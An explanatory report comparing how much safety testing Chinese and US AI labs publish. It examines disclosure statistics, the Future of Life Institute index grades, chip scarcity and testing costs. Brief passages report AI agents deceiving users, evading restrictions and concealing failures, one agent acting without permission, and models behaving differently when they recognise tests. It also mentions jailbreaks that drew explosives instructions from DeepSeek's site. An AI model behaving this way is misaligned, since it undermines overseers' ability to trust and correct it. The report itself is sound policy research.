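# Why Chinese AI labs publish less safety testing than US frontier labs: compute, firm size, competition and liability compared

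## The labs, the tests and the explanations offered

Safety testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any structured attempt to find out, before or after release, whether the model can cause or assist serious harm. Developers of the most capable models do much of this testing themselves, and some publish the results. Leading American developers publish far more than leading Chinese developers do. The research firm SemiAnalysis could find published results for only a small fraction of the models released by nine Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

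Observers usually give four reasons why Chinese labs publish less safety testing than US frontier labs: they have less computing power, they are smaller, competition discourages delay, and they face less pressure from product liability law. Two rival explanations are what regulators require and the belief that a lab behind the leaders has less need to test.

These claims are all about testing, but almost all the evidence is about publishing. What a lab publishes may not match what it tests or what it spends. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety evaluations in the accompanying documents, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run some without reporting them. These two possibilities need different explanations, because a chip shortage could stop a lab from running tests but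 could hardly stop it from reporting tests it had already run.

### The developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the main frontier labs, meaning developers whose best model is the most capable available or close to it. Meta and xAI (SpaceXAI in some 2026 coverage) are the other two American developers compared here. Both are subject to the same courts as the frontier labs, and US export controls do not cut them off from chips.

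The Chinese labs fall into two groups. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are established technology companies with large businesses outside AI. The online *LLM History Series* lists their model families as Qwen, Doubao, Hunyuan and Ernie, respectively. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun are younger and depend mainly on their models for business. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) traces DeepSeek to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Z.ai to Tsinghua University. Moonshot has money from Alibaba and Tencent. In December 2025, the paper put the value of Alibaba's parent group at about $380 billion, Z.ai at $5.6 billion and Moonshot at $4 billion. Estimates for DeepSeek ran from $1 billion to $150 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. These figures are dated, but the difference in scale between Alibaba and the start-ups is clear.

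Most of the Chinese labs release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall them. The French company Mistral does the same and serves as the European comparison.

### A testing programme, step by step

A full programme has eight steps, and each draws on chips, specialists and calendar time in different proportions.

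Safety testing begins with specialists working out how a model might lead to harm and deciding which threats to test for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that most developers with a published policy concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Choosing these threats requires people who know virology or network intrusion, but hardly any computing power.

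Someone then has to build tasks that a model can pass or fail. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, lists the usual formats. An automated benchmark is a set of problems that a computer can run and score. In red-teaming, people look for ways to misuse the model, as an attacker would. A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Bengio and colleagues explain that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. New tasks therefore have to be built, at further expense, for each generation of models.

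Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompting, extra training or many attempts. Without it, a test can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have failed a task only for lack of a code editor or a second try. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo argues that proper evaluation takes far more than sending questions to a public service; evaluators need the training infrastructure, saved versions of the model and data on its internal activity. Elicitation requires many chips and occupies engineers who could be improving the next model.

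Running the tests costs chips where the tests are automated. An uplift study needs volunteers and supervision over a longer period, with little computing.

Next the lab tests its safeguards, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring, by having red-teamers try to get past them. Users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards from their own copy, so a good result on the company's own app is weak evidence of how safe the downloaded version is. Testing for these models has to measure what they can do without safeguards.

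A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models, with or without privileged access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most such work uses only public information and public products. They propose four levels of assurance, of which the lowest already matches the best current practice and the top two are, in their view, not yet feasible. Deeper testing requires giving outsiders access to confidential systems, so lawyers and security staff have to settle terms first.

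The two countries also differ in their supply of reviewers. The United States has non-profit evaluators such as METR. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's self-described counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes did not appear set up to test models independently. Graylin and colleagues note that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill but develops its own models. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, runs safety assessments for which companies can register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Independent groups are scarce, which ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes more to a near-total lack of funding than to a lack of interest.

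Before releasing a model, a developer compares the test results with its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, OpenAI requires extra safeguards for a model at its "High" level and halts development at "Critical" until the safeguards are adequate. Meta does not release a model it rates "High". Acting on a bad result takes time, possibly a lot. An open-weight developer also cannot reverse a release. Transformer cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which still circulates although its hosts withdrew it after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

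The last step is publication, usually in a system card, a document released with the model that reports its test results and safeguards. A lab that has completed the earlier steps can write one with little extra work. The main drawbacks are that competitors read the card and a plaintiff's lawyer might read it too.

The entries below are rough inferences from the work involved; they do not come from any lab's accounts.

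| Step | Chips | Specialists | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | Almost none | A few subject experts | Short |
| Building tasks | Little | Many | Long, with regular upkeep |
| Elicitation | Heavy | The lab's own engineers | Moderate |
| Running tests | Heavy if automated, light in human studies | Moderate | Short if automated, long in human studies |
| Testing safeguards | Moderate | Red-teamers | Moderate |
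| Outside review | Moderate | The evaluator's staff and the lab's | Long, including negotiation |
| Release decision | None | Senior staff | As long as any delay lasts |
| Publication | None | Writers and lawyers | Short |

Estimates of the total cost of testing are rough. In 2024 Wilson put the cost of a good set of pre-release evaluations at about $235,000. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* allows $25 million for a large American lab, roughly a thousandth of its estimate for a next-generation training run. People at AI labs told its author that ten times as much was more accurate, because most of the burden lay in "complexity, personnel, and delay". The blog Strange Loop Canon objected that no organisation can separate testing from its other work so neatly, and that the coordination slows everyone down. He replied that his higher figure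 already included this. Neither side has published accounts to support its position, but they agree that computing is the smaller part of the cost, at least for a rich American lab.

### Two kinds of test under one word

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, or act outside human control. Chinese regulators require public generative AI services to undergo a content-security assessment, which looks mainly for politically or socially prohibited output. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes 31 risk categories, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms and a long set of questions that the model must answer or refuse correctly.

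A content-security assessment measures what a model will say to an ordinary user, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what it can do for a determined one. A model could refuse every question about Tiananmen Square and still write working attack code, or the reverse. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Graylin and colleagues report that in China it has more often referred to public safety and social stability. A Chinese lab can therefore truthfully claim extensive safety testing without having run any dangerous-capability evaluations. For the same reason, counts of "safety tests" that mix the two kinds can be misleading.

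### What each explanation predicts

Chinese labs themselves put forward the compute explanation. They say US export controls restrict their access to the best chips, and they cut testing because it uses chips they need for training or customers. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, several people in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners, and that if the United States were serious about safety, it would let them have more computing power. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they may still be right. If they are, a shortage of chips should reduce elicitation and large automated runs but not the steps that need no chips. A Chinese lab would still choose which threats to test for, publish a safety framework and report whatever small tests it could run. A looser version of the argument is that adapting models to Chinese-made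 chips also takes up engineers' time, which could leave less for the specialist steps. Even that doesn't explain why a lab would leave finished results unpublished.

The size explanation holds that large firms test more because they can spread the fixed costs of testing over more customers. A set of cyberattack tasks, for example, costs about as much to build for a lab with few customers as for one with hundreds of millions. If so, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance should test more than DeepSeek, and Google more than Anthropic, while small labs should rely on free public benchmarks and on evaluators they can hire. It is hard to decide whether to count the size of the parent company or of the model team, because a rich parent helps only if it provides the team with money and people.

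According to the competition explanation, labs cut testing to release models sooner. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Labs in both countries should therefore test less when rivals are close, mostly by cutting slow pre-launch tests and keeping those they can run afterwards. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, by Thorbecke, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. But American labs also release models frequently. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026 and at least 10 to 12 from five American ones, though the American count includes variants and updates. An explanation based on competition alone would have to show why competition reduces testing more in China.

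Liability gives developers a reason to test because they fear paying damages. Under strict liability, a maker is responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, whereas fault-based liability requires the injured party to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. If weak liability explains the gap, testing should concentrate on harms people can sue over, such as injury to an identifiable user or a leak of private data. Testing should be thinnest for a biological attack, where victims would struggle to trace the harm to one model and the damage could exceed the company's assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because liability cannot make it bear the full loss. Small labs become judgment-proof at lower levels of harm, so the liability and size explanations both predict less testing by them. Liability may also encourage testing but discourage publication,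 since a published warning can become evidence that the developer knew of the risk.

The two rival explanations are regulation and lag. If regulation decides how much labs test, they should be testing what their regulator asks for and little else. Lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a capability and another developer's model matching it. A lab with a long lag may reason that its marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, is small. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu came close to this argument when he wondered, in remarks that Thorbecke relays, whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies debate.

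### Why compare labs within one country

Typical Chinese and American labs differ in nearly every way, including their chips, courts, regulators, investors and distance from the frontier, and how often they release weights. Each explanation fits these differences, so comparing typical labs can't show which explanations are correct.

Alibaba and DeepSeek differ in size and in access to computing, but they answer to the same regulator and courts, and both face US export controls. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Alibaba has an extensive cloud business, while DeepSeek and Z.ai lack large-scale infrastructure. If Alibaba tests no more than DeepSeek, both the size and compute explanations become doubtful. In the United States, Meta and xAI can be compared with Anthropic in a similar way, since neither export controls nor lenient Chinese courts could explain why an American lab tests little.

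The method has limits. Size and computing power tend to go together in China, so a difference between Alibaba and DeepSeek would not show whether size or computing power mattered. Mistral helps separate the two because it is a young open-weight developer that American export controls do not cut off from computing power. The effect of national law is even harder to isolate because every lab in a country faces the same law. Testing the liability explanation requires comparing firms with different exposure to foreign courts, or comparing firms before and after a change in the law. With only fifteen developers in the comparison, one founder's convictions can outweigh any of these causes.

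## How much safety testing Chinese and US labs disclose

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by the nine Chinese labs introduced above. The Indian Express reports that 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model. Nine models, or 1.1% of the total, had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information that was too general to count.

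### What the 3.6% measures

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers listed 741 models built for products and 116 research models, and recorded when each became public, under what licence, and whether people could download its weights. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted only numbers or substantive findings about harmful output, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count statements that the company had trained the model to be safe or had evaluated it.

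Under these rules, a toxicity score counts as much as a test of whether the model can help build a weapon. The number of models with published dangerous-capability evaluations is therefore at most 31, and probably much lower.

SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's test results toward its smaller versions. If a lab releases a model in six sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest, which is the most likely to be dangerous, its disclosure rate is about 17%. A lab that releases only the largest size would score 100% for the same work. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank companies by these percentages, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

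Leaving out the 116 research models would raise the rate only to 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to product models. Leaving out small variants could raise it more. If just one release in ten were a flagship, there would be about 86 flagships, and the 31 results could cover at most 36% of them. That is ten times the headline rate, but most flagships would still have no published safety result. The one-in-ten share is only an illustration of how much the percentage depends on what counts as a model.

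This objection applies less to the timing of the results. For 22 of the 31 models with a published result, that result came after launch. A late result can still help users, and the lab can act on it by changing a model that runs on its own servers, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release an open-weight model.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Theirs is not necessarily close to 100%, because OpenAI and Google also release small and specialised models, and under the same rules a flagship model's system card would not count for those. The Indian Express says only that leading American companies have published safety reports or cards for some major launches.

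SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The number of small model variants the companies released doesn't affect this claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. The standard is still demanding, since a lab that published excellent cyber tests and nothing else would fail it.

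None of these figures measures how much testing the labs did. SemiAnalysis said that a company may have run a test even if the documents it searched contained no result.

### One flagship from each company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a better comparison between countries, because its sheets on testing cover one flagship model from each company. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a 35-question survey, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators had no fixed weights, and not every expert graded every domain. The overall score is the average across domains, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth zero.

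Much of that score has little to do with testing, since it also covers whistleblowing policies, military work, whether the company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The risk-assessment domain is more relevant. It covers a lab's dangerous-capability evaluations, its methods for eliciting those capabilities, human uplift studies, independent review of its results, outside testing before release, and bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws.

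The fourth column below gives the number of areas, out of five, in which the company reported any risk test, however thin. The areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misalignment, and manipulation. The counts come from the grading sheets for that domain.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Areas with reported tests (of five) | Current harms |
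|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 5 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | 5 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4 | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | 0 | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | 4 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0 | F |

The institute concludes from the overall scores that inadequate safety is a global problem, because one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. But the grading sheets on testing show that all five American companies reported some dangerous-capability evaluations for their flagship models, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral reported none.

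The same split appears in published safety frameworks, which all five American companies have and the other four do not. It is hard to say whether the frameworks lead to more testing or the reverse, because a framework commits a lab to running certain tests, but a lab that already runs them has more reason to write one. One of the four is Mistral, a French company, so conditions in China alone cannot explain the split.

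A LessWrong post, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, claims that all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI. The index's risk assessment grades narrowly support this for the three Chinese companies it covers, which each got an F while xAI got a D-. The overall scores do not support it, because Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than xAI.

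### What the American labs report

The entries for biological and chemical weapons show what the leading labs disclose. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get Claude Opus 4.7 to help with known weapons. It said it could not be confident whether the model had crossed its threshold for known weapons, but judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions and on problems drawn from 52 laboratory protocols. It had also given those problems to 12 scientists with PhDs. It rated the model's capability as "High". Meta found that Muse Spark reached its "high risk" threshold without safeguards, and said that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

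All of these results are somewhat unflattering. They also let outsiders check the testing. For example, a biologist can argue that the questions were too easy or that 12 scientists are too few.

xAI has tests in as many areas as Meta, but its disclosure is far thinner. The sheets cite pages 2 to 4 of the Grok 4.1 model card for all of xAI's tests, against pages 15 to 70 of Meta's report on Muse Spark. xAI relied largely on existing question sets and reported no tests of automated AI research. One reviewer saw "gaping holes". The difference between Meta and xAI is at least as striking as the one between xAI and the Chinese labs.

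The three leaders each got a C+, and the grading scale describes a C as partial assessment with little outside input. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations or a human uplift study of its flagship model, though Anthropic had run two uplift studies on an earlier model, Opus 4.6.

American labs also keep some results private. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish what they find before release, and that it has the final say on what goes into the system card. Some findings from government testers stay internal. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of outside tests. The frontier labs therefore test more than they publish, though how much more is unknown.

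### What the Chinese companies get credit for

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers. They credited it with some safety research built into its products and with arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats from its internal use of models. Its dedicated safety team slightly raised its grade for safety frameworks, although it has published no framework.

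Z.ai disclosed little testing that earned credit. It reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but the grading sheet does not count this as risk assessment. Z.ai also stated in the survey that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release. When other companies mention no outside testing, readers can't tell whether any took place.

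Reviewers credited Alibaba with stronger benchmark results than they expected and with dividing safety work between the Qwen model team and the company's security team. They also praised it for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for dealing properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. This praise is hard to reconcile with the risk-assessment sheet for Qwen 3.5 Max, which records no misalignment or capability tests. Reviewers may have given more weight to openness about an incident than to a testing programme.

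The institute lists no progress for DeepSeek. The sheet for DeepSeek's V4 model records no dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, outside testing or bug bounty.

The Chinese companies do better in the current-harms grades, where Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta and xAI. These grades draw partly on benchmarks from outside institutions such as Stanford University, so a company cannot avoid a bad result by not publishing it. They suggest that Chinese and US models differ less in behavior than the companies do in disclosure. The comparison is rough because the domain also includes lawsuits and scandals. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors, and Meta over harm to children. DeepSeek did poorly on the benchmarks themselves.

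Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and have since fallen to a D- and an F respectively. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers of the earlier edition thought mandatory content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than their Western counterparts on some indicators. Neither requirement obliges labs to test what their models can do.

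The index omits six of the nine companies that SemiAnalysis counted: ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. The first three are among the largest technology companies in China. Alibaba and Z.ai have nearly identical scores, but with so many companies missing, this one pair cannot show whether large Chinese companies generally disclose more than small ones.

### Z.ai's change of approach in August 2026

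The index's evidence stops in early June, and Z.ai has disclosed more since then. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a CyberGym score of 84.5%, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

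Z.ai had also published a CyberGym score for GLM-5, but presented it as a measure of ability. This time it published the scores with a warning and delayed the release. That is much closer to how a frontier lab uses a dangerous-capability evaluation, although Z.ai still had no published framework setting in advance which score should cause a delay.

*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) suggests that Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to explicitly stage a release over safety concerns. It also notes two weaknesses. Z.ai set a date for releasing the weights before it had finished testing, and it did not say whether it would test the model after someone had deliberately removed its safeguards. The second weakness is more serious for an open-weight model.

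The published scores for GLM-5.3 cover only cyber risk, so they do not contradict SemiAnalysis's finding about frontier text models. But they show that a Chinese lab can publish such results when it wants to.

### Could the index be missing Chinese disclosures?

The institute probably missed some safety test results, though these would be unlikely to change the risk-assessment grades. It says it applied consistent search protocols to every company, but it does not state in its methods which languages its staff searched in. They could have missed a result that appeared only on a Chinese website. They would also have missed anything a company gave to its regulator in confidence.

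Some indicators also favour Western companies by rewarding reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and signing the European Union's code of practice, which Chinese companies have less reason to do. The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with government in other ways. To reduce the bias, it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

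The survey is also biased against companies that don't answer it. Many of the details about outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their survey answers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not reply, so reviewers had only those companies' public documents.

These biases probably affect the overall scores more than the findings on testing. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish major technical reports in English for an international audience of developers. A lab that had run a substantial set of biological or cyber tests and wanted to report them could easily do so there. It is more plausible that Baidu or Tencent, which the index does not cover, has published test results in Chinese that have gone unnoticed.

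### Evidence of testing that labs did not publish

According to Arab48, DeepSeek says in a public document about how it trains its models that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests and has internal systems for managing risk. It does not tie these statements to a result for a particular model, so SemiAnalysis would not count them. The statements may well be true, but they do not show whether DeepSeek tests if its models will help with weapons or only if they produce prohibited and offensive output.

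DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published safety results later that year, alongside its paper on R1 in the journal *Nature*. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers show that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project, which tracks Chinese media, tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running. They report that they easily obtained instructions for making explosives and toxic substances.

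DeepSeek was therefore able to compare its model with its rivals' and willing to publish a poor result. This weakens the idea that Chinese labs run extensive tests and hide the results out of embarrassment. However, jailbreak tests are easier and less expensive to run than dangerous-capability evaluations.

According to the grading sheet for GLM-5, Z.ai released the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but there are no details of those evaluations. If the entry is right, Z.ai did some safety testing on GLM-5 and left the results out of its public documents.

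The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, and sees this as surprising agreement between leading Chinese and US developers on the need for safeguards. But signing is weak evidence of testing, and one reviewer for the index dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

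Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and it highlighted this in its prospectus for investors. But Inferential Gap reports that an independent tracker found that, by the February 2025 deadline, the company had provided no evidence of carrying out any of the commitments' five main parts.

### Tests by outsiders in China

Some information about Chinese models comes from organisations that did not build them. CAICT, the state research institute, published its first safety evaluations in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. It has since also tested models for hallucination, in which a model states something false as though it were true. According to a reader's comment under ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10%. Hallucination can cause harm,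 for instance when someone asks for medical advice, but a low rate would not show whether a model can help with an attack.

Other Chinese tests come closer to measuring dangerous capabilities. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The Indian Express mentions a Reuters report that, in tests, Chinese AI agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures.

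Outside tests provide some of the safety information that labs don't publish, but they cannot replace a lab's own tests. Outsiders can retrain an open-weight model to draw out more of its ability, but usually only after release, when it is too late to keep the weights private. Their findings also don't show what the developer knew when it released the model.

### Spending

None of the fifteen developers compared here appears to publish what it spends on safety testing, and the index has no indicator for it. A few rewards are public because the labs advertise them. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first method that reliably got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on biological questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a similar discovery. OpenAI also says it offers to pay its outside evaluators, but doesn't say how much. The cost of staff, chips or delay can't be estimated from these sums.

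The largest Chinese figure comes from an internal letter of July 2026, in which Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie announced a plan to commit resources on the order of ten billion to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Inferential Gap takes the currency to be yuan, which would make the sum about $1.5 billion, roughly sixty times the $25 million that Astral Codex Ten allowed for a large American lab's testing. Interpretability research may eventually improve safety tests, but the planned sum does not show how much Z.ai has spent on them.

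Without spending figures, published results are the main evidence of how much testing labs do, and they show only a minimum. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind must have done at least the work they describe. For the Chinese labs, the minimum is close to zero, apart from some refusal tests and Z.ai's recent cyber scores. It seems unlikely that they have matched the American labs' testing by running large programmes of dangerous-capability evaluation and saying almost nothing about them, particularly when they eagerly publish their other benchmark scores, but no one outside the companies can rule it out.

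The gap in published dangerous-capability evaluation is therefore large and well established. The gaps in testing and in spending remain unmeasured.

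## Compute: what testing costs in chips and whether scarcity explains the gap

According to the compute explanation, a lab that is short of chips cuts safety testing before it cuts training or the service it sells to customers. Customers pay straight away and training leads to the next product, but a safety test brings in no revenue and may give the lab a reason to delay a launch.

The US export controls that Chinese labs blame for the shortage tightened in stages. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and other chips above certain speeds. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese buyers, and a year later the United States restricted those too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that Chinese companies could still buy the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, until April 2025.

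Alvin Wang Graylin heard at the World AI Conference that chip scarcity makes labs cut corners, but the people who told him this had other reasons to want looser export controls. Graylin and colleagues report that export controls and US blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance, and that the most frequent request was for Washington to take companies off its lists. Graylin names no lab that cancelled a test for lack of chips. He also found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as complying with rules and mostly leave the risk of losing control of AI out of their priorities. Labs with that attitude might skip safety tests even if they had plenty of chips.

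### How scarce chips are

Researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The American figures below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Chinese total comes from ChinaTalk and includes chips acquired up to about the same time.

| User | Estimated H100-equivalents | 90% range |
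|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| All users in China | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The five American labs together had about twice as much computing capacity as all of China, whose total also has to cover surveillance, video recommendations and every other use of AI chips. The Chinese total may be too high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million. That total would roughly fit an estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

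Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, though Epoch AI has not yet published matching figures for individual Chinese labs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development in the year to mid-2025. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024.

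Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese labs, and start-ups in particular, lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Even if Washington lifted every restriction, a start-up that can't afford more chips would still be short of them.

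Chinese labs get around the chip shortage in several ways. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest source is remote access to data centres abroad, at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, followed by Chinese-made chips at 0.90 million. Legal imports and smuggled chips each add about 0.45 million. Practitioners told Graylin that frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which labs access through offshore partners. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language technology news, lists a June report that big Chinese companies increasingly buy Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly.

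Chinese-made chips are improving but remain harder to use. Graylin's contacts put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading ones. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which was not due in full until the last quarter of 2026. Z.ai has already trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made processors. Engineers have to spend time adapting models to these chips, which Graylin counts as a burden of the controls alongside the lost computing power.

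The clearest public sign of scarcity came from Moonshot. Within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had nearly reached its capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it", it wrote in a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches.

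Moonshot had already run short of computing capacity earlier in the year. After it released K2.5, some business customers committed tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its computing resources, according to a Chinese media report cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). A safety team at such a company would be competing for machines with customers who had already committed money to use them.

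### What a round of tests costs

Suppose a lab has 500 tasks that test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or act outside human control. The model attempts each task ten times, since it may succeed only occasionally, and each attempt uses five million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

500 tasks × 10 runs × 5 million tokens = 25 billion tokens

At $2 per million tokens, this costs $50,000. Elicitation and safeguard tests repeat much of the work with different set-ups. If that takes twenty times as much computing, the cost is $1 million. These numbers are illustrative, and no lab has published its own figures.

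The $2 price is reasonable for a Chinese model. DeepSeek charged $1.32 per million tokens read and $3.96 per million written at peak times in September 2026, according to the cost notes in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026). AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, read far more than they write. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark of drug research, reading accounted for about 95% of the tokens Claude Opus 5 used. With that mix, DeepSeek's prices average about $1.45 per million tokens. Opus 5 cost about $6 per million, so the same illustrative programme would cost $3 million at Anthropic's prices.

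A lab running its own model pays less than the list price, which includes a profit margin. But the list price is a fair measure of what testing costs a lab with no spare capacity, because it could have sold every token it uses for testing.

Published costs per run are lower than the illustrative $10. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. The table applies this cost and the two highest averages in *DrugTargetWorld* to the same 5,000 attempts.

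| Basis | Cost per run | 5,000 runs | Twenty times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative assumptions | $10.00 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average of 21,730 agent runs | $1.84 | $9,200 | $184,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drug-research tasks | $2.02 | $10,100 | $202,000 |
| Claude Opus 5, drug-research tasks | $4.14 | $20,700 | $414,000 |

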